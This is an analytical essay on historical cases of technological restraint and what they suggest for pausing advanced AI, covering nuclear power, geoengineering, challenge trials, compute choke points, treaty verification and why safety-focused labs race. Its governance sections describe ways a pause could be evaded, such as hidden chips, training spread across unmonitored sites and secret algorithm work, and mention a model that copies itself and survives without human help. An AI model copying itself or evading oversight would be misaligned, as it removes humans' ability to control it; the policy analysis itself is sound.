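The United States never banned nuclear power, but for decades almost nobody there started building a reactor. AI Impacts says safety oversight made American plants ten times more expensive to build. Heninger reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build, but doesn't explicitly attribute the whole increase to regulators. Brian Potter's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, confirms the ninefold rise in cost. Plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost about $9,000.

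Regulation certainly contributed. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new requirements to plants that were already half built. If a new rule means that a pipe has to pass through a steel beam, an engineer can easily add a hole to the drawings. But once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut and reinforce it, or engineers may have to redesign the whole pipe system while other crews wait. A 1980 study of nuclear building sites found that workers lost or wasted nearly three quarters of their hours. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants.

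It is much harder to say how much of the ninefold rise regulators caused. Potter cites a 1980 estimate that new rules between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s nearly tripled the cost of a plant. He also cites *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a study by engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for the claim that regulation caused at least 30 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1988. But the study's figure covers only the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, and the longer period from 1976 to 2017. Early in that period, the direct cost of the shell was only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant. On the other hand, the 30 per cent includes only direct interference with building work for safety reasons. Safety also influenced the design of the shell, so the full effect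 of regulation on its cost was probably larger.

Costs also rose because workers often stood idle waiting for tools or materials. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that already found rising costs in 1968, before most of the new rules, and some of those increases affected coal plants too. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) notes that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. A company that cancels a reactor because electricity demand has fallen short of its forecast is not exercising restraint.

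Koomey and colleagues were replying to a paper in which Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus argued that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises that paper's evidence from 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much less in most of the other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. Koomey and colleagues objected that the paper left out interest payments, which are large when a plant takes ten years to build, and that the South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility without an independent audit. They read the same data as showing that costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s. Both sides think national institutions make a large difference. The American cost increase was unusually large, and regulation was one of the main reasons,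 but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for the whole ninefold rise.

AI Impacts adds that opposition to nuclear power raised costs indirectly, because fewer plants meant fewer chances to learn. In the usual model of learning, the cost of a unit after x units is

C(x) = C(1) × x⁻ᵇ

so each doubling of production cuts the cost by the fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.32, for example, the saving is about 20 per cent. But across 107 American plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. A shortage of practice can't explain an increase that happened while the industry was building dozens of plants.

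The learning argument better explains what came next. After decades with hardly any orders, few American suppliers still made reactor-grade parts, and few contractors knew how to meet the standards. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost nearly $35 billion instead of $14 billion, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026). AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, an opinion piece in favour of building more, reports that the second reactor was much cheaper than the first. China has controlled its costs by building steadily. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger regulation and domestic supply chains to countries that want to do the same.

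Technology companies that need electricity for AI have revived American interest in new nuclear reactors. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton warn in *New Nuclear Responsibility* that delays and cost overruns ended earlier revivals. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects that the rush is pressuring regulators to relax established safety principles.

### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. In the most discussed method, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 lowered global temperatures by around 0.6°C for more than a year, according to Santa Clara University's *An Ethical Evaluation of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*.

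AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the atmosphere to limit climate change would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world $1–10 trillion a year in benefits by mid-century. The benefits would be hundreds or thousands of times the direct costs. This estimate counts most of the damage from climate change as avoided, so it depends on the particles working roughly as hoped. The report allows up to about $100 billion a year for side effects such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer harvests. Skeptical Science's *Revisiting the Geoengineering Question* warns that the particles could disrupt rainfall and damage the ozone layer, and would do nothing about the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic. A country that sprayed them might also get the blame for any late monsoon, since nobody could easily prove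 that it wasn't responsible.

Climate scientists long avoided even writing about geoengineering. Only one or two papers a year appeared until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, published an essay arguing for research. By 2009 there were more than fifty a year. If one eminent scientist could end the taboo, it probably depended more on people's reputations than on a settled judgement about the evidence.

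Restraint on outdoor experiments lasted longer. Heninger knew of two attempts between 2010 and 2023 to test stratospheric particles outdoors, and neither went ahead. AEI's *The Promise of Geoengineering* describes the better known one, Harvard University's SCoPEx, a balloon that would have released a few kilograms of material such as calcium carbonate. In 2021, Indigenous Saami leaders and environmental groups objected to a first flight in Sweden, which would only have tested the equipment. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

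Governments say they won't consider geoengineering until they know more about its risks, and opponents of experiments say nobody should release particles that haven't been shown to be safe. Together these positions could postpone a decision forever. Heninger thinks this explains the restraint better than two more familiar arguments, that geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions and that no international body exists to govern it. Large countries often act in their own interest when international law is unclear, so the lack of a governing body wouldn't necessarily stop them.

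The restraint has weakened since then, although nobody has tried to change the climate. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released small balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits". Stardust, another start-up, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. That year a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on climate cooling, including some small outdoor experiments. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that scientists' attitudes are beginning to shift as climate forecasts get worse.

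Opponents have been active too. *We know enough to categorize Stratospheric Aerosol Injections* describes a September 2025 review in which 42 experts assessed five schemes for the polar regions, and calls stratospheric particles "a dangerous distraction" from cutting emissions. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, and many other American states considered bans or strict limits between 2024 and 2026, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). Scientists once kept the subject out of their journals by mutual disapproval, but opponents have turned to the law because disapproval doesn't stop a company that can raise its own money.

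### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a dummy injection and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the disease, so they need far fewer people and can finish in about two months.

Such trials have an ugly history. At the Willowbrook School in New York, researchers infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis between the 1950s and the early 1970s. After this and other scandals, Congress passed a law in 1974 that created institutional review boards, the ethics committees that decide whether medical research can proceed. The boards have since approved challenge trials for dozens of diseases, including malaria and cholera.

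In 2020 about 38,000 people volunteered for challenge trials of Covid vaccines. The first Covid challenge trial, in Britain, began only after regulators had approved several vaccines, and it studied the infection rather than a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that earlier challenge trials could have made vaccines available two months sooner. It assumes that they could have started in July 2020, when the ordinary final-stage trials did, and taken two months instead of four.

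This conflicts with another figure in the same study. Before a challenge trial, researchers have to manufacture the virus to medical standards and find a dose that makes people only mildly ill. Heninger says this usually takes 12 to 18 months and never less than eight. To be ready by July 2020, they would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. If they had started in January 2020 and taken eight months, the trial would have ended around November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced their results. The two-month gain would have required much faster preparation. Heninger also describes a plan that would have saved six months by exposing volunteers directly to people who were ill, but he calls it very speculative.

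His estimates of lives lost also vary widely. A two-month gain would have prevented 90,000 to 110,000 American deaths if it had removed two average months from the pandemic, but about 20,000 if it had only brought forward the drop in deaths between the first and second years. Multiplying by six, as he does to estimate deaths worldwide, gives 120,000 to 660,000. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a separate estimate that challenge trials could have saved one to eight months, and at least 720,000 years of life for each month. All these figures depend on manufacturers having enough doses ready.

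Heninger attributes the delay to review boards being blamed for harm but getting little credit for benefit. Researchers become famous if a trial leads to a great discovery, but if a volunteer dies, people will ask why the board allowed it. A board that expects no credit for success has a reason to refuse a trial even when the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, however many lives the trial might save. Researchers can't appeal the decision, and nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if the board had approved the trial.

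This is a plausible account of why boards are cautious, but Heninger gives no example of one that rejected a Covid challenge trial. Drug companies may just have preferred the method they knew. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* quotes a specialist who points out that ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 participants were practical because so many Americans were catching Covid. It also quotes a doctor who thought the benefits were too uncertain to justify infecting anyone. By contrast, *Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically* finds the risks clearly acceptable for eligible volunteers.

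### Who would have gained?

The main objection to these examples is that a technology that would benefit the world may not tempt any particular actor to pursue it. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the examples show strong resistance to temptation, and is unsure whether the actors gave up closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The case studies include figures that allow a rough comparison.

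| Technology | Estimated value to everyone | What one actor might have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Cheaper American nuclear power | $16 billion a year and up to 20,000 lives a year, if it replaced coal | Very little for a utility that could use natural gas instead |
| Covid challenge trials | Trillions of dollars in total | Perhaps billions of dollars for a vaccine company |

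A large country would get between a hundredth and a thousandth of the world's gain from geoengineering, mostly decades from now, so governments have lost little by waiting. The nuclear figure depends on a fifth of American electricity moving from coal to reactors much cheaper than any the country has built recently, an assumption based partly on the disputed South Korean costs. Even then, Heninger finds that reactors would only have matched natural gas on price. Most of the benefit would have been cleaner air, which utilities can't sell.

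The vaccine companies are the most doubtful case. Heninger reasons that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars more by selling two months earlier. His colleague is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly. A company that was going to sell every dose it could make would have gained little by starting sooner, unless it took sales from a rival.

The objection is weaker when the actor is a government, because governments routinely spend money on benefits that no company can sell, such as public health. The German government was responsible for the people who would pay the higher bills and breathe the dirtier air, and it closed the reactors anyway. Germany is therefore the best evidence of the three cases that a society can turn down something valuable. But it lost a few billion dollars a year, which a rich country could easily afford. A technology that promised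 its owner hundreds of billions would be much more tempting, and AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

### When restraint does harm

Germany's decision to give up nuclear power has caused thousands of deaths, if the estimates are even roughly right. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, natural gas about 3 and nuclear power about 0.03, according to the Our World in Data figures that Heninger uses. Germany was still burning coal when it closed its last reactor. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation in the Fukushima accident, which prompted Germany's decision, although many more people died as a result of the evacuation.

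Some of the caution about nuclear power was justified. Potter notes that engineers had not designed nuclear plants to withstand earthquakes until a company proposed one at Bodega Bay, California, near the San Andreas fault. Local protesters helped to stop that plant in the 1960s. Safety rules also help explain why nuclear power has killed so few people. The mistake was to judge reactors against perfect safety instead of against the coal plants that would run in their place.

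The restraint on geoengineering is harder to judge. Opponents may have prevented a catastrophe if the particles would do serious damage, but if they would work, every decade of delay could eventually lead to deaths. Blocking small experiments makes it harder to find out which is true, and a government that turned to geoengineering in the middle of a climate emergency would have to deploy it worldwide without having tested it on a small scale.

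## What did successful restraint have in common, and does AI share it?

Nobody has a complete list of the technologies that people refused to build. Maas thinks his own list is too short. Some decisions left no public record, and in other cases nobody now realises the technology was ever an option.

People who search for restraint sometimes mistakenly count technologies that were simply poor. Maas includes the electric car, which had a large share of the American market in the 1900s. He says it lost that share because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time are a likelier explanation. He also includes a ten-year American military programme to build "machines that think", which lost its funding in the early 1990s, though nobody then knew how to build such a machine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists airships among the plausible cases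 it has not yet investigated, but airlines had a good reason to prefer aeroplanes.

We have no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out, so we learn little from counting the cases on a list. It is more useful to ask whether each case is real. A real case should meet three conditions: the technology was feasible, somebody able to build it wanted it, and they refused for some reason other than cost or failure.

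Germany's closure of working reactors clearly counts as restraint. Teller's ten-gigaton bomb does not, because no armed force had a use for it, and mirror life does not yet count because nobody can make it. Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons is harder to classify because both cost and political opposition mattered. Most decisions have similarly mixed motives, so cases count as restraint to different degrees. AI Impacts uses a narrower definition, limited to concern about harm to others. It leaves out fear for oneself, which could matter a good deal with AI.

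### What the cases share

| Case | Private gain given up | Visibility | Choke point | Capable actors | Shared norm | Duration | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Small in peacetime | Fair | Approved workshops | One government, many domains | Against shooting at people, not against owning guns | About 250 years | Secret gun-making in Sendai |
| Nuclear weapons | Large for a threatened state | Fair | Enriched uranium and plutonium | 31 countries by 2012 | Strong | Since the 1960s | Several; nine countries have the weapons |
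| Biological weapons | Modest for a nuclear power | Poor | None | Many countries | Strong | Since 1969 | Huge Soviet programme |
| Recombinant DNA | Large for the scientists | Fair, through publication | None during the pause | A small field | Strong within the field | Seven months | None |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Poor | None | Many clinics | Strong | Since 2015 | Three children |
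| Mirror life | Small so far | Untested | A few large funders | None yet | Growing | Since 2024 | None |
| Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | Billions of dollars a year | Good | Government licences | Utilities in each country | National only | Since 1990 in Italy, 2023 in Germany | None |
| Solar geoengineering | About $10 billion a year for a large country | Good for large-scale use | None | Large countries, some companies | Strong, now weakening | Since 1974 | Small balloon releases |
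| Covid challenge trials | Perhaps billions of dollars for a company | Good | Ethics boards | A few drug companies | Strong | About a year | None |

A choke point is a scarce input or a required permission that lets somebody monitor or limit a technology. The entries are rough judgements, and the table leaves out technologies that nobody restrained. Some of those may have had the same features, so the table can suggest which conditions help but can't prove that they do.

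The most common condition is that the private gain from going ahead was small. In most of the cases that lasted for years, whoever held back gave up little or could easily bear the loss. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, though American protection made up for much of what allies gave up. The biologists of 1974 also gave up something they badly wanted, but only for seven months.

Nearly every case of restraint involved a norm, but norms are weak when violations can be hidden, as the secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Norms often take hold after a shocking event. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and that opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. It is hard to tell whether such events cause the opposition or just give opponents a memorable example.

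Most restraint that lasted also survived some cheating, because one violation did limited harm. We call nuclear non-proliferation a success even though nine countries have nuclear weapons.

### How AI compares

Of the conditions that helped past restraint succeed, limited private gain is the one AI seems to share least. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and often less effective than conventional ones. Nuclear weapons are very valuable for deterrence but have no commercial use. AI is valuable to both armies and companies, and demand from each strengthens demand from the other.

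Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a project was long and uncertain and would produce nothing to sell until it was finished. A half-finished atomic bomb is worthless, whereas companies can sell every AI model they build on the way to superintelligence. No case in the table combines military and commercial value on this scale. Recombinant DNA is the nearest civilian example. Within two years of the pause, Genentech was pitching bacterial insulin to investors.

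AI's general usefulness also makes a ban hard to define. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report on how developers could prove claims about their systems, describes broad bans on AI as unlikely to succeed for this reason. AI Impacts points out that a nuclear power station is recognisable early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. A ban on only the most capable systems would avoid part of the difficulty, since companies could keep selling their existing systems.

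AI is more like nuclear weapons in having choke points, at least for now. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model. A few factories make virtually all of the best chips, using memory and manufacturing equipment from a handful of suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

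In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the researcher Muhammad Amir disputes the comparison. He argues that inspectors can examine the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but AI depends on data, algorithms and talent spread across the world economy. Within a year of the United States restricting chip exports, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. This is good evidence that export controls don't stop a determined rival. But Amir gives compute the same weight as talent and data, although compute is much easier to find. SMIC is also a large company with known factories, so inspectors would know where to go if China agreed to let them in.

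The comparison with uranium applies only until a model has been trained, because a trained model is a file. The largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and each can run on a few chips. In this respect a dangerous model would be more like a biological weapon, which people can copy from a small sample and hide in an ordinary laboratory.

The number of capable actors is small, as it was in gene splicing in the early 1970s, but it is unlikely to stay small. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) describes how cheaper training lets more actors reach any given level of performance and lets each actor get better performance from the same budget. The leaders may therefore stay ahead while many others reach a dangerous level of capability that the leaders reached a few years earlier.

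There is no general norm against building more capable AI. A taboo once restrained geoengineering research, but that field was small, and AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work on a subject so many people have already committed their careers to. Self-preservation might make up for the missing norm, because a developer who loses control of a superintelligence is among the victims. The closest parallel is the scientists who turned against mirror life. But self-preservation won't restrain a government or company that thinks the danger is imaginary.

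AI Impacts also worries about how much failure the world could tolerate. Someone who fears nuclear waste probably thinks that two power stations are about twice as bad as one, but a single AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a regime as successful as nuclear non-proliferation would still be inadequate. Mirror life is again the nearest comparison, but restraint there is untested, so it doesn't help as a precedent. However, a dangerous AI system might give some warning, or others might be able to contain it, in which case imperfect restraint would be worth much more.

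Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the right historical model depends on AI's characteristics. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, something like nuclear governance may suit it. If it is very dangerous and easily accessible, the rules for genetic engineering are a better guide. AI could shift from the first case to the second as it becomes cheaper to build, which would leave governments with far less to inspect.

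### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is about that move. It examines whether governments that later decided to halt the most advanced AI would still be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, but the paper doesn't argue for halting now.

Barnett starts from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather all sizeable clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as they leave the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models. Each state would let the others check its compliance.

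He then lists fifteen ways in which such a regime could become harder or impossible. They fall into four groups:

- **Hardware.** Smuggling and ordinary sales could scatter so many chips that nobody could find them all. States might stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.
- **Compute limits.** Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a dangerous training run might eventually fit below any workable limit. Developers could also learn to train one large model across many small, unmonitored sites.
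- **Dangerous models.** Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who might run it. They can't solve this by ordering the developer to delete it, because training leaves many copies on many machines and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone.
- **Politics.** The economy may come to depend on continued progress, AI companies may lobby against limits, and war between the United States and China would end any negotiation.

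Barnett rates five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse. Two are algorithmic progress and the arrival of much more efficient kinds of AI, which are hard to undo because people can't unlearn a method. The other three are the development of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of one that can copy itself and survive without human help. The political problems are mostly easier to reverse. A state that refuses inspections today may accept them later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the START treaties on nuclear arms.

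He recommends five measures that stop well short of a halt. Governments should find out where AI chips are, and could require new chips to report their location in order to work. They should use export controls to keep chip-making concentrated, and fund research into monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use. They should also require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and protect employees who speak out. Finally, the United States and China should start exchanging information about data centres and AI progress.

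Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. The argument has a weakness, since someone could have made it at any time in the past ten years and could make it for the next ten. But a register of chips would be a small burden compared with the harm of discovering too late that one was necessary. The measures that change who may own chips are harder to accept. Barnett would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead, and this would make everyone more dependent on a few very large companies.

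### How long a pause could last

Even a well-monitored agreement would probably weaken with time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, examines this problem in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), focusing mainly on agreements between rivals. A front-runner can also slow down alone, but only until its rivals catch up.

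Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If it halves every h months, a secret project with a fraction f of the leader's compute catches up with a paused leader after

h × log₂(1/f)

months. With a tenth of the compute it needs a little over two years, and with a hundredth about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers need compute for their experiments, or speed up if AI systems do the research. Barnett cites estimates that run from a threefold to a sixtyfold improvement a year. At the top of that range, the project with a hundredth of the compute would catch up in just over a year.

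Governments could also slow this down by restricting research, as the draft treaty would. Carlsmith thinks a government could do this fairly effectively at home, because states already ban some research on pathogens and chemical weapons. He is much less hopeful that one country could confirm that another had stopped. The United States could watch for new Chinese data centres, but it couldn't easily rule out a small state programme looking for better algorithms. Barnett is slightly more optimistic, because few people can advance the frontier and others might notice if they disappeared into a secret project. However, the Soviet Union hid tens of thousands of people in its biological weapons programme.

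In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a related problem in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. The more chips a country has, the faster it could reach the frozen frontier if it cheated, and the less time the other would have to respond. Closer monitoring can make up for this, but eventually it costs more than one of the countries gains from the agreement.

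In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Cooperation can hold until the catch-up time falls to about 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving monitoring costs extends cooperation to month 32, while doubling them rules it out from the start. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, since Gan assumed the payoffs and took several other inputs from a scenario.

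The mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that an agreement should limit both the number of chips and their use. Carlsmith reaches a similar timescale through a different argument. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but doubts that a pause could last decades. A few years would be far longer than the Asilomar pause but far shorter than the NPT has lasted.

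### Inspection and permission to continue

Arms control agreements outside the nuclear field have seldom included inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that required verification, but only two major ones for other weapons since the Second World War. One covers chemical weapons, and the other, on conventional forces in Europe, has since collapsed.

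*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence, draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why arms control is difficult. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn secrets that would help an enemy. The problem is smallest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is separate from everything else the state does. AI in general meets neither condition, so the paper expects arms control for it to fail. It considers an agreement limited to superintelligence more likely to work, because states that feared extinction would accept losing some secrets.

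Carlsmith identifies a further difficulty if the parties want to resume development once it is safe. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that doesn't build AI and will keep the company's secrets. No such neutral body exists between the United States and China. If American developers had to explain their next model to an agency with Chinese staff, the US government would assume that the methods would reach Beijing, where they might help a secret programme. The two sides could share everything, but the leading side would lose its advantage. Or they could agree to stop without a procedure for restarting, which is simpler but probably harder to win support for.

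None of the cases in the table solves this problem. The NIH could relax its rules on gene splicing because it had no rival to fear, and inspectors never had to approve improvements to nuclear weapons.

### When restraint could make things worse

Restraint delays whatever good AI would do. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve at first, when researchers have the most to learn about safety, but not for decades. Someone who puts the risk from AI below 1 per cent to begin with has a much weaker case for a long pause.

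Carlsmith is more worried about the concentration of power. To stop AI development everywhere, an agency would need to know what people are doing with computers everywhere, and it would have to be very intrusive to catch secret work on algorithms. The danger is greater if the same agency also builds the AI. Without a neutral regulator, an international regime might end up as a single joint project or as one dominant country enforcing rules on the rest. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He notes that unrestrained development could also concentrate power, in a company or government that wins the race.

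Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states if they regulate their own companies while others do not, or if they give a rival time and information to catch up. A freeze that kept every country in its current position would avoid this, but countries that are behind may refuse to sign it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar lesson from early attempts at nuclear control: rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

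Carlsmith still thinks governments should build the ability to stop, and that a few extra years could matter a great deal. He rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical safety research and work only for a ban. He also thinks some advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit that slowing down for safety could help a dictatorship gain permanent power.

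## Why would a safety-minded developer want to lead?

Some of the people who most fear advanced AI have founded companies to build it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the fullest explanation of why.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) notes that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and that models had improved predictably as it grew. Training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could afford to use much more computation. Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and thought nobody knew how to make such a system reliably safe.

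It concluded that a safety-minded organisation had to work on frontier models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, don't work on small models, and researchers need to see how any method's results change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, the proof will probably have to come from large models too. Paying to use another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need the model itself to examine its inner workings or change its training.

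*Core views* predicts rapid progress but does not claim that Anthropic's absence would make no difference. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, came closer to that claim in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, and that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". "Nearly" implies that a refusal would gain some time, but he evidently thinks a careful developer can do more good by being among the leaders than the delay would do. Such a developer could study the dangers early, show its rivals that precautions are practical, tell governments what is coming, and slow down when it matters most. Its efforts may make the winner safer even if another company finishes first.

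### Which benefits require a lead?

Safety researchers need models nearly as capable as the best, but a model a few months behind the leader's will probably have most of the same problems. Anthropic acted on this reasoning at first. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, and it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable.

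OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also reports that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models. The trouble with this argument is that the next model is always likely to be more informative than the last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time would have taught researchers about as much about dangerous AI as studying bacteria teaches about human psychology. He thought the models of 2026 were finally worth slowing down to study. The same reasoning could be used to postpone a slowdown again, unless developers decide in advance how capable a model must be to justify one.

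In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a careful company's influence on its rivals the "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

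This is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which could mislead other companies about what candidates care about. Cheap practices will also spread more easily than expensive ones.

Amodei admits that the Race to the Top involves a tradeoff, because the leading company has the most influence on the others, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz sees no need to race for first place to set an example, since a company that isn't leading still has some influence.

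A developer that wants to influence governments mainly needs to be credible to them. OpenAI claimed in its 2018 charter that arguing for good policy would not be enough and it had to be at the cutting edge. Anthropic planned for the possibility that nobody can make advanced AI safe, in which case its job would be to prove this and warn governments so that they could stop dangerous projects. A warning from a company that stood to lose its business would carry weight, much as the mirror-life warning did when it came from scientists who had hoped to make mirror cells. But the senators who held the AI hearings also listened to Bengio and Russell, who weren't speaking for AI companies. A company's warnings can also invite suspicion. The Decoder reports that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition.

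A developer needs a lead if it wants to slow down and work on safety until rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls burning the lead. It also has to be first if it wants to decide how the first very powerful system behaves and what people use it for.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit counterweight to Google, much as Altman had suggested in his email to Musk.

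If the aim is for somebody careful to build AGI, it shouldn't matter who that is. OpenAI accepted this in its charter, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough and how close it was. Two companies that each expected to finish within two years could also each wait for the other to stop competing.

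OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* but left it out of its new principles in April 2026. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls this a complete reversal of OpenAI's earlier position on competition, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that the new text strongly emphasises economic benefits. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not clearly withdrawn the promise.

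Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. The researchers who had built OpenAI's lead did not get to decide how the company used it. Hao describes the founders' departure as partly about safety and partly about who would control the technology.

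Critics argue that distrust of existing AI developers keeps producing new competitors. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

The critics also think these companies started much of the race they feared. Hao reports that Google's leaders agreed to pool the company's computing power for one giant model only after OpenAI alarmed them by releasing ChatGPT in late 2022. She found that Chinese companies and investors also began spending heavily on such models only after ChatGPT's release.

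The usual reply is that the field would have grown anyway. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind large language models, in 2017. Amodei thinks the method is so simple that powerful AI emerges almost by itself from data and computing power.

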